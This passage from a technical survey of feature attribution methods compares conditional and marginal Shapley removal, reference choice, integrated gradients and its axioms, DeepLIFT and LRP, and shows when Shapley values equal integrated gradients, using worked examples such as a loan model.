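Sundararajan and Najmi give examples that are more troubling for conditional removal. In one, the model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. Almost all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. For a rare explicand with x = y = 5, the output is 25, and conditional removal assigns 11.25 to each feature. Someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from such scores that it uses a forbidden feature.

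The sign of a score can also mislead. Another of their models is 100x + y, with three equally likely inputs, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Conditional removal gives y a score of about 16 at (1,0) and about −8 at (1,1), even though the model's output rises with y. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, which adds 100 to the output, so y gets credit for what it reveals about x.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the explanation includes. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, its marginal scores were zero, but it received conditional credit, and the other features became relatively less important.

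Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional removal violates linearity also depends on which features are listed. They explain y² with y as its only feature and x with x as its only feature, and the scores don't add up to those for y² + x. If both features are listed for all three models, y scores 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for y² + x, so linearity holds.

Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate in practice. If none of the explicand's values occurs elsewhere in the data, conditioning on any one feature leaves only the explicand. Every feature then gets the same score, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar inputs avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores changed with the definition of "similar".

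### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal has its own drawback, since it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur. In the duplicate example, half of the inputs it uses to remove a single feature have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, or the reverse. The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's outputs on them may be arbitrary, and these outputs are averaged into the scores. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this a garbage-in, garbage-out problem.

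Two models can therefore agree on all real data and still get different marginal scores. If x₁ = x₂ throughout the data, the models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ return the same output on every real case. Their marginal scores at (1,1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10), while conditional removal gives (1/2, 1/2) for all three. If people care only about what a model does with real cases, these marginal scores differ even though the models are the same in every way that matters to them.

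Developers could exploit this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, but conditional removal gave similar explanations for the two networks.

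Sundararajan and Najmi consider a non-zero score for an unused feature misleading in a fairness check, while Frye and colleagues consider a zero score misleading when other features carry the same information. They disagree about what such a check is for. A marginal score of zero is good evidence that the model doesn't use sex as an input, but little evidence of whether its predictions are associated with sex through other inputs. A conditional score can reveal that association, but it can't show whether the model uses sex as an input.

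Frye and colleagues also tested the rules on a problem with a known answer. They generated datasets of 10,000 points with 20 features each, in which all the features of a normal point are noisy readings of one hidden value. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly. An explanation counted as wrong if those five features did not get the five highest scores. Marginal removal was wrong in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most, and conditional removal was wrong far less often. Marginal removal can combine features from points with different hidden values, which creates a new outlier, so the detector's output was often high even when the five features were absent. The task favours conditional removal, because its outliers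 are defined as points that break the correlations in the data, but it does show that marginal scores can miss the reason a person would give.

Covert and colleagues argue more generally that conditional removal is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Suppose that γ(x) is the true probability of an outcome given all the features. The laws of probability then imply that the probability given only the features in S is the average of γ over the conditional distribution of the rest. In the duplicate example, anyone who knows that x₂ = 1 can work out that the output is 1, but marginal removal gives 0. On this view, v(S) represents what an observer can learn from the features in S, and a feature's score measures the information it provides.

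Frye and colleagues checked this interpretation on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug to the inputs agreed with that drug's conditional importance in the original forest. This link to the real outcome holds only if the model is accurate. For a poor model, conditional scores describe how informative the features are about the model's output, which may have little to do with the outcome.

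### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal removal for understanding how a particular model works and conditional removal for learning about the process that produced the data.

Their first example is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They acknowledge that this is expected, since marginal scores in a linear model measure exactly this change. The result still matters to an applicant, because changing a feature that the model ignores can't change the decision.

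The second example uses gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores spread credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. However, marginal scores worked about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for conditional scores took six hours. A researcher who wants scores that are "true to the data" can therefore sometimes get them by changing the model.

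*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a rule that also uses interventions but lets them affect other features. The scores then depend on why the features are correlated. They equal the marginal scores if two features share a common cause, because setting one doesn't change the other, and the conditional scores if each feature influences the other. In the duplicate example, if x₂ causes x₁ in the world, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal to 1, and the features share the credit equally. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, the only feature the model uses, so the scores are (1, 0). This rule requires knowledge of the causal relations among the features. Janzing and colleagues avoid this requirement by considering only the numbers entered into the program.

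For exact duplicates, one can also treat x₁ and x₂ as a single player, which then scores 1 under either rule. Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* describes a similar grouping of systolic and diastolic blood pressure, which treatment usually changes together. Grouping avoids impossible combinations within the pair, but the joint score doesn't show which member the model uses.

### When the rules agree

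Fumagalli and colleagues prove three conditions under which the choice makes no difference:

- If the model is linear, marginal removal equals baseline removal with the average input, E[X], as the reference.
- If the features are independent, conditional removal equals marginal removal.
- If the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature when the others are fixed, all three rules agree, again with E[X] as the reference.

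The average output of a linear model is its output at the average input. If the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the rest. A multilinear model may contain products of features, such as x₂·x₃, but if the features are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages.

Even for a linear model, conditional removal can give different scores from marginal removal, as the duplicate example shows. Chen, Janizek and colleagues use the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and explain the input (1,1,1). The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3 however the features are correlated. If features 2 and 3 have correlation ρ and feature 1 is independent of both, the conditional scores are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so a strong positive correlation makes the last two nearly equal.

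The loan model, z = x₁ + 4·x₃ + 3·x₂·x₃, is multilinear but not linear. Suppose half of all applicants have each advantage and the explicand is again (1,1,1). The average input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which describes no possible applicant but works as a reference. The table compares a population in which all the features are independent with one in which applicants have a steady income exactly when they have no other debts, and only x₁ is independent of the other features.

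| Population and rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features, all three rules | 0.5 | 1.125 | 3.125 | 4.75 |
| x₂ = x₃, baseline at the mean | 0.5 | 1.125 | 3.125 | 4.75 |
| x₂ = x₃, marginal | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| x₂ = x₃, conditional | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 4 |

The baseline scores don't change, because they depend on the data only through the mean. The marginal and conditional scores have a smaller sum because the average of z is now 4 instead of 3.25. Conditional removal also gives x₂ and x₃ equal scores, since knowing either one is enough to know the other. Feature 1 scores 0.5 in every row because it is independent of the others and its term is separate.

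### The same choice in gradient methods

Gradient-based methods with a reference face much the same choice, although they don't remove features one subset at a time. Integrated gradients multiplies an average derivative by the feature's change from the reference, so a feature that equals its reference value scores zero. In the loan model, moving the reference from (0,0,0) to (0,1,0) changes the scores from (1, 1.5, 5.5) to (1, 0, 7), just as it did for the Shapley values. With a black image as the reference, a black pixel always scores zero, even if its blackness affects the classifier's output.

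Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that when a lender refuses an applicant, the reference should match the applicant on features that nobody can change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant could change.

The reference can also be a population. Expected Gradients, the counterpart of marginal removal, averages integrated gradients over inputs from the data. Pliatsika points out that switching populations changes the sum of the scores by the difference between the model's average outputs on the two populations. A 75-year-old man's predicted mortality may be far above that of the general population but typical for men his age, so a score that is large in one comparison may be zero in the other. Pliatsika proposes that every explanation come with a card that states the reference data and the removal rule, among other choices. Choosing a reference population is different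 from putting a contrast into the target, which changes the number being explained.

Hentschel (2026) argues in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, a self-published working paper, that there is nevertheless a natural default for the baseline. An explanation should show why the model predicts f(x) rather than a neutral value f₀, such as the average outcome. In a nonlinear model, the average input generally doesn't produce f₀, but many other inputs do. Hentschel therefore uses real inputs with predictions close to f₀ as baselines and averages the resulting integrated gradients, weighting them so that the baselines' average prediction is exactly f₀. The scores sum to f(x) − f₀, and the method doesn't require modeling the distribution of the features.

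The argument succeeds against references that give the wrong total. In Hentschel's example, f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂ with independent standard normal features, the average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the average input is 1. The argument is weaker as a reason to require each reference to be neutral. Expected Gradients also explains the difference from 2 in this example, because its references are neutral on average. Hentschel calls its scores biased only because they differ from those of the new method.

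The new method also loses linearity, a property of ordinary integrated gradients. Its reference population depends on the model, so the scores from explaining two models separately needn't add up to the scores for their sum. In the example, the two terms get (x₁ − 1)² − 2 and x₂ when explained separately, but about (x₁ − 1)² − 1.56 and x₂ − 0.44 when explained together. Hentschel's claim that the method inherits the axiomatic properties of integrated gradients is therefore too strong. Using real inputs as references also doesn't guarantee realistic inputs along the path, because a point halfway between two real images is a blend of both.

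Hentschel's experiments show how much the reference matters in practice. For a neural network that predicts house prices, the overall importance of the features under the new method had a correlation of 0.996 with that under Expected Gradients. For individual houses, however, the most important feature under the new method differed from that under Expected Gradients or a mean-input reference in roughly 17 to 20% of cases. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the correlation with Expected Gradients was 0.989, but the two methods agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of images. The new method's correlation with an all-black reference was lower, at about 0.75.

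## How do gradients give scores that add up?

Completeness concerns how much the target differs between two inputs, but a derivative describes the target's behavior at only one. Integrated gradients therefore averages derivatives along the line between the two inputs. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation get their scores from a single backward pass through the network, and each modifies that pass differently.

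### Where a single gradient fails

The derivatives in a plain gradient are rates of change, so they can't add up to a change in the target. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative at the explicand by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵉᵢ · ∂γ/∂xᵢ(xᵉ).

According to Ancona and colleagues, gradient × input was first proposed as a way to sharpen attribution maps. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that the method implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. It treats the target as linear between zero and the explicand, with the target's gradient at the explicand as the slope.

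Gradient-times-input scores are complete if the target is linear. The loan model, z = x₁ + 4·x₃ + 3·x₂·x₃, is not linear, and its derivatives are 1, 3x₃ and 4 + 3x₂. Every feature of the explicand equals 1, so gradient-times-input gives the same scores as the plain gradient, (1, 3, 7). These sum to 11 instead of 8 because x₂ and x₃ each get the full 3 points from their joint term.

Gradient-times-input can also give a feature too little credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use the target 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(s), a common building block of neural networks, is the larger of s and 0. The target rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient-times-input gives x no credit, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a two-input network with the same problem, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1,1), setting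 either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so removing one feature at a time also gives both features zero credit.

Gradient-times-input can also jump. For a single unit with output ReLU(x − 10), the score of x goes from zero just below x = 10 to slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output has barely left zero. The constant −10, called the bias, accounts for the difference between the score and the output.

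### Averaging the gradient along a line

Integrated gradients follows the target all the way from the reference to the explicand. The points on the straight line between them are

x(α) = xʳ + α(xᵉ − xʳ), with α running from 0 to 1.

On this line the target depends only on α, so the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

γ(xᵉ) − γ(xʳ) = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) γ(x(α)) dα.

Feature i changes at the constant rate xᵉᵢ − xʳᵢ. By the chain rule, the derivative inside the integral is the sum over all features of (xᵉᵢ − xʳᵢ) · ∂γ/∂xᵢ(x(α)). Integrating each term of this sum separately gives one score per feature:

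φᵢ = (xᵉᵢ − xʳᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂γ/∂xᵢ(x(α)) dα.

The scores are complete because they are the parts of an integral that equals the whole difference.

In the loan model, the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1) consists of the points (α, α, α). The derivatives there are 1, 3α and 4 + 3α, and their averages are 1, 1.5 and 5.5. Each feature changes by 1, so these averages are the scores, and they sum to 8. In the flat example, x = 2α on the line. The derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives x the full credit of 1.

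The derivatives must exist at almost every point of the line. ReLU has no derivative at 0, but a line usually crosses these kinks at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception, max(x₁, x₂), where the line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs along the kink and integrated gradients is undefined. Targets with jumps are a separate problem because the derivative doesn't capture the jump.

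In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m points, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With m = 1, the only point is the explicand, and the loan model's scores are (1, 3, 7) again. With m = 10, they are (1, 1.65, 5.65), which sum to 8.3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum with the actual difference and raising m if the two are far apart. They estimate that 20 to 300 points are enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. Comparing the sum with the difference can't detect errors in individual scores that cancel out.

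They also used the scores to find a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though they had different neighbours. The network did not fully combine its information about atoms and pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond contributed identically.

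### The axioms behind the method

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to satisfy a list of axioms:

- **Sensitivity:** if the explicand and the reference differ in one feature and the target differs too, that feature has a non-zero score. A second part, the dummy axiom, gives a score of zero to any feature on which the target doesn't depend.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that return the same output for every input have the same scores.
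- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the difference in the target.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a·γ₁ + b·γ₂ are a times the scores for γ₁ plus b times those for γ₂.
- **Symmetry:** two features have the same score if swapping them never changes the target and they have equal values in the explicand and equal values in the reference.

Gradients fail the first part of sensitivity in the flat example, but they satisfy implementation invariance, because a derivative depends only on the function, not on how a network computes it. Integrated gradients inherits this property.

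The formula comes from economics. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1974, and economists use it to divide the cost of a shared project. Each feature corresponds to one participant's demand, the target to the cost of meeting all the demands, and the reference to zero demand. As all demands grow in proportion from zero, each participant pays the marginal cost of each unit they add.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) describe the Aumann-Shapley value as an extension of the Shapley value to infinitely many players, each with a negligible contribution. This is like cutting every feature into thousands of thin slices and adding the slices in random order, so that all features grow at nearly the same pace. They question how well this setting fits a model with few features, any of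 which may matter a lot.

### What the axioms leave open

A straight line is only one way to get from the reference to the explicand. A path method integrates the derivatives along some chosen path x(t):

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂γ/∂xᵢ(x(t)) · xᵢ′(t) dt,

where xᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. If the path doesn't depend on the model, the method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance.

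The path determines how the loan model's 3 joint points are divided. The score of x₂ is 3 times the integral of x₃ with respect to x₂, which is the area under the path on a graph with x₂ on the horizontal axis and x₃ on the vertical. The area under the straight line is 1/2, so x₂ scores 1.5. If x₂ lags behind, as on the path (t, t², t), the area is 2/3 and the scores are (1, 2, 5). If x₃ rises to 1 before x₂ moves, the scores are (1, 3, 4), and if x₂ rises first, they are (1, 0, 7). Each path that changes one feature at a time gives the scores for one order of the features, and the Shapley value is the average of these scores over all orders.

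Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line with two claims, both of which need correcting. They first claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness, citing Eric Friedman's theorem about cost sharing. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found that Friedman's theorem doesn't transfer directly to neural networks. In cost sharing, a larger demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, and this admits methods that the theorem excludes. For example, the path in the loan model could take a detour. With x₃ at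 0, x₂ rises to 1, then x₃ rises to 1, x₂ falls back to 0, x₃ falls back to 0, and finally x₂ and then x₃ rise to 1 again. If x₁ rises once, the scores are (1, −3, 10). They sum to 8, but x₂ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers z.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such results with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. The axiom requires that no score be negative if the target never falls as features move from their reference values towards the explicand. For smooth targets, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction along the path. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this family, so these axioms can't be used to choose between them.

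The claim about symmetry has a different gap, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas pointed out in 2021. The axiom applies only to features with equal values in the explicand and equal values in the reference. It doesn't constrain the path for an explicand such as (1, 2), so a method can follow the straight line where the axiom applies and a different path in all other cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged. The path must then have the same shape for every explicand and reference, up to stretching. Symmetry forces a straight line from all zeros to all ones, so the path must be straight in every other case too.

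That result still assumes a single monotone path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove characterizations that don't, and these show more clearly what distinguishes integrated gradients from the Shapley value:

- **Proportionality** is the condition from Sundararajan and Najmi's result about integrated gradients. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), with a reference of zero, it requires the total of 64 to divide into 16 and 48. Integrated gradients does this, but the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality singles out integrated gradients when combined with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and independence from units. Sundararajan and Najmi had omitted non-decreasing positivity, which left their result open to counterexamples.
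- **Symmetric monotonicity** compares features across models. If the derivative for feature i in one model is never larger than the derivative for feature j in another, the score of i per unit of change must not be larger either. A feature that doesn't change scores zero. With completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, this again leaves only integrated gradients for smooth targets.
- **A rule for products of powers** divides the credit according to the exponents. Take x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with a reference of zero and both features equal to 2. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, while the Shapley value gives each a half. Smooth targets are limits of sums of such products, so the rule and a continuity condition determine all their scores.

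How persuasive these are depends on the features. Proportionality suits investors who put dollars into one fund, because their contributions share a unit. A steady income and a long history with the bank have no common unit, so adding them has no clear meaning. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural in cost sharing, and doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose.

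### Paths designed for images

Researchers have proposed other paths for images because attribution maps from integrated gradients are often speckled, with high scores on scattered pixels that seem irrelevant. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the speckling to the straight-line path, which introduces fine texture and noise at the same rate as large shapes. Networks can respond erratically to fine detail, and integrated gradients adds up these responses.

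Kim and colleagues use a path that introduces the large shapes first. Singular value decomposition writes the difference between the image and the reference as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The largest patterns begin to appear first, and a parameter controls how much the patterns overlap. At one extreme they appear one after another, and at the other the path is the usual straight line. Each image needs only one decomposition. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better results on quantitative tests than earlier path methods. They acknowledge that the decomposition guarantees a good approximation of the image at each stage but does not guarantee faithful scores.

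An earlier method, Guided Integrated Gradients, moves the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. Its path depends on the model, so linearity can fail. Other earlier methods keep the intermediate images realistic by using a generative model, which must be trained separately.

Kim and colleagues' method keeps completeness, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, but it doesn't keep all the axiomatic guarantees of integrated gradients, although they say it does. For example, an image might have two white pixels in its top row and one white and one black pixel in its bottom row, with an all-black image as the reference. At their recommended setting, the black pixel brightens to about 0.4 along the path and then turns black again, so it can have a non-zero score even though it is the same in both images. The two upper white pixels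 change at different rates, so their scores can differ even if swapping them never affects the output. Kim and colleagues prove symmetry for rotations and reflections of the whole image, not for swaps of two pixels.

### Averaging over references

Expected gradients, which some software calls GradientSHAP, can be written as a single average:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵉᵢ − Xᵢ) · ∂γ/∂xᵢ(X + α(xᵉ − X)) ].

The average is over random references X and over α, which is uniform between 0 and 1. To estimate it, one can repeatedly draw a reference and a point on its line and calculate the gradient there, instead of computing a full integral for each reference.

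Suppose again that half of all loan applicants have each advantage, independently of the others, and the explicand is (1,1,1). x₂ gets credit only when the reference has x₂ = 0. Its score is then 3 if the reference has x₃ = 1 and 1.5 if the reference has x₃ = 0. Each case makes up a quarter of the population, so the expected score for x₂ is 1.125. The expected scores for all three features are (0.5, 1.125, 3.125), the same as the marginal Shapley values for this population.

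Lundstrom and colleagues show that the axioms carry over with small changes. For example, symmetry now also requires that swapping the two features leave the distribution of references unchanged.

### Changing the backward pass

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid the repeated gradient calculations. An ordinary backward pass multiplies the weights along each route from the output to a feature. At every nonlinear unit σ on the route, it also multiplies by the derivative σ′(s), where s is the unit's input. It then adds the products for all routes. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP's ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule perform the same calculation with a different factor in place of σ′(s).

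| Method | Factor at a nonlinear unit | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | σ′(s) | xᵉᵢ |
| LRP, ε-rule | σ(s) / s | xᵉᵢ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (σ(s) − σ(sʳ)) / (s − sʳ) | xᵉᵢ − xʳᵢ |

Here sʳ is the unit's input when the network runs on the reference. The ε in the name is a small number the rule adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero. DeepLIFT's factor, which Shrikumar and colleagues call a multiplier, is the slope between two points on the unit's curve, whereas a derivative is the slope at one point.

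A unit that outputs ReLU(a + b − 10) shows the difference, with a = 9, b = 3 and a reference of zero for both. The value inside the ReLU rises from −10 at the reference to 2 at the explicand, and the output rises from 0 to 2. DeepLIFT's factor is 2/12, or 1/6, so a scores 1.5 and b scores 0.5. The ε-rule's factor is 2/2 = 1, so a scores 9, b scores 3 and the bias scores −10. Gradient-times-input also gives 9 and 3.

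Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and 0.5, like DeepLIFT. The unit is off for the first five-sixths of the line and on for the rest, so its average slope is 1/6. The two methods agree on any single unit of this kind, because the average slope between two points is the total rise divided by the distance. They can differ when units feed into one another, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes, while integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes.

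For a ReLU unit, σ(s)/s equals the derivative, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The ε-rule is therefore identical to gradient-times-input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series. If the network also has no biases and the reference is zero, every sʳ is zero and DeepLIFT gives the same scores. Integrated gradients does too, because the same units stay on as the input is scaled up from zero, so the gradient is constant along the line. With a zero reference, any disagreement among these four methods in a ReLU network therefore comes from the biases.

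The ε-rule can fail with other nonlinear units. The sigmoid, for example, equals 0.5 at s = 0, so σ(s)/s becomes very large when s is near 0, and a few features receive nearly all the credit. Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting scores were not meaningful.

They also found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, especially for simple models. Sarpong and Commey describe a stronger relationship, in which DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients as the change in the input becomes small. But for a smooth target, both methods then reduce to the gradient times that change, so this convergence is little evidence that they agree for a distant reference such as a black image.

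The approximation fails for networks that multiply units together, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), the output is 2·2 = 4, and at the reference (0, 0) it is 0. If the backward pass uses the Rescale rule for the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative for the product, each feature scores 4. The scores sum to 8, twice the correct total, for the same reason that gradient-times-input counted the loan model's joint points twice. Integrated gradients gives 8/3 and 4/3, which sum to 4.

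DeepLIFT also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B return the same output for every input. At (3, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also treats the two networks differently, but this depends on how its rule handles the biases. If the rule assigns a share to the biases, as the ε-rule above does, both networks get (3, −1). If it divides that share among the features, the scores differ in the same way as DeepLIFT's.

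### Shapley values inside the backward pass

The Rescale rule can also give a score of zero to a feature that matters. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and both reference values are zero, the ReLU is active and its multiplier is 1. The two contributions of x₁ cancel, and x₂ gets all the credit.

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of a unit's input. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, it averages the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part. Here the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. Adding the 3 first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it second raises the output by 2, so its average effect is 2.5. The negative part's average effect, calculated the same way, is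 −0.5. The ReLU's output is subtracted from x₁, so x₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and x₂ gets 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. These scores equal the Shapley values in this case.

Deep SHAP uses the same idea more widely. It divides the Shapley values for each small part of the network by the changes in that part's inputs to get multipliers. In the example ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂), it splits the product's value equally, so each feature scores 2 and the total is correct. Ancona and colleagues (2019) point out that the chain rule doesn't generally hold for Shapley values, so combining exact values for the parts may not give exact values for the whole. This is why Deep SHAP's scores for x₁·x₂·x₃ depended on which two features the network multiplied first.

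## When do Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same numbers?

Both methods give the loan applicant's features scores of 1, 1.5 and 5.5, although integrated gradients averages derivatives along a line and the Shapley value uses only the target's values at eight inputs. A result from game theory explains why the scores match and shows for which other targets they do. For the remaining targets, the two methods can even rank different features as most important.

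The comparison assumes that both methods use the same reference and that the Shapley values come from baseline removal, which sets absent features to their reference values.

### Features that are partly present

A value function covers only features that are entirely present or entirely absent. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended it to everything in between. Give each feature a number tᵢ between 0 and 1. The multilinear extension is

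M(t₁, …, t_d) = Σ_S v(S) · ∏_{i in S} tᵢ · ∏_{j not in S} (1 − tⱼ).

We can read tᵢ as the probability that feature i is present, independently of the others. Each product is then the probability that exactly the features in S are present, and M is the expected value of v. If every tᵢ is 0 or 1, M equals v(S), where S is the set of features with tᵢ = 1. In the loan model with feature 1 absent, v is 0 with neither feature 2 nor feature 3 present, 0 with only feature 2, 4 with only feature 3, and 7 with both. M is therefore 4·(1 − t₂)·t₃ + 7·t₂·t₃ = 4t₃ + 3t₂t₃, which has the same form as the loan model.

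M is linear in each tᵢ when the others are fixed. No other function with this property has the same values at the corners, where every tᵢ is 0 or 1. This follows because a linear function's values at two endpoints determine its values between them, and we can apply this to one variable at a time.

Because M is linear in tᵢ, its derivative with respect to tᵢ is the expected amount that feature i adds to the features already present. On the diagonal, where every feature has the same probability t, a particular set S of s other features is present with probability tˢ(1 − t)^(d−s−1). Integrating the derivative from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

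Σ_S [ ∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)^(d−s−1) dt ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over the sets S that do not contain i.

The integral in the first bracket is the Shapley weight. To see this, write B(a, b) for the integral of tᵃ(1 − t)ᵇ from 0 to 1. Integration by parts gives

B(a, b) = a/(b + 1) · B(a − 1, b + 1).

Applying the step a times leaves the integral B(0, a + b) = 1/(a + b + 1), and the factors from those steps multiply to a!·b!/(a + b)!. Therefore B(a, b) = a!·b!/(a + b + 1)!. With a = s and b = d − s − 1, this is s!·(d − s − 1)!/d!, the weight in the Shapley formula.

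Random arrival times give the same result without calculus. Suppose each feature arrives independently at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature is already there with probability t, so the integral is the average of what feature i adds when it arrives. All arrival orders are equally likely, so this average is the Shapley value.

For income in the loan model, the derivative on the diagonal is

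4(1 − t)² + 4t(1 − t) + 7t(1 − t) + 7t².

The four terms correspond to adding income to no other features, to feature 1, to feature 2, and to both. Integrating the terms gives them the same weights as in the Shapley formula, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the score is again 5.5. Before integration, the terms sum to 4 + 3t, which is the derivative that integrated gradients averages.

### Why multilinear targets give equal scores

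Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same scores when the target is multilinear. Let feature i move a fraction tᵢ of the way from its reference value to its explicand value, and write G(t₁, …, t_d) for the target at the resulting input. When every tᵢ is 0 or 1, G equals v(S), where S is the set of features with tᵢ = 1. If the target is multilinear, G is linear in each tᵢ, so it is the multilinear extension M of v. By the chain rule, the derivative of G with respect to tᵢ is (xᵉᵢ − xʳᵢ) · ∂γ/∂xᵢ. Integrating this along the diagonal gives feature i's integrated-gradients score, and because G = M, it also gives the feature's Shapley value.

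The proof only requires the target to be multilinear in the box between the reference and the explicand. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows that the equality also holds after adding any function of a single feature, such as x₁² or log x₃, to the target. Both methods attribute the full change in that function to its feature. Averaging over references also preserves the equality, so expected gradients gives the marginal Shapley values for these targets.

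This can save a lot of computation. The loan model has no interaction among more than two features, so its derivatives change at a constant rate along the line, and their average equals their value at the midpoint. A single gradient at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) therefore gives the exact attributions, (1, 1.5, 5.5). For any multilinear formula, Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of terms times the square of the number of features. The usual Shapley formula requires 2ᵈ values for d features.

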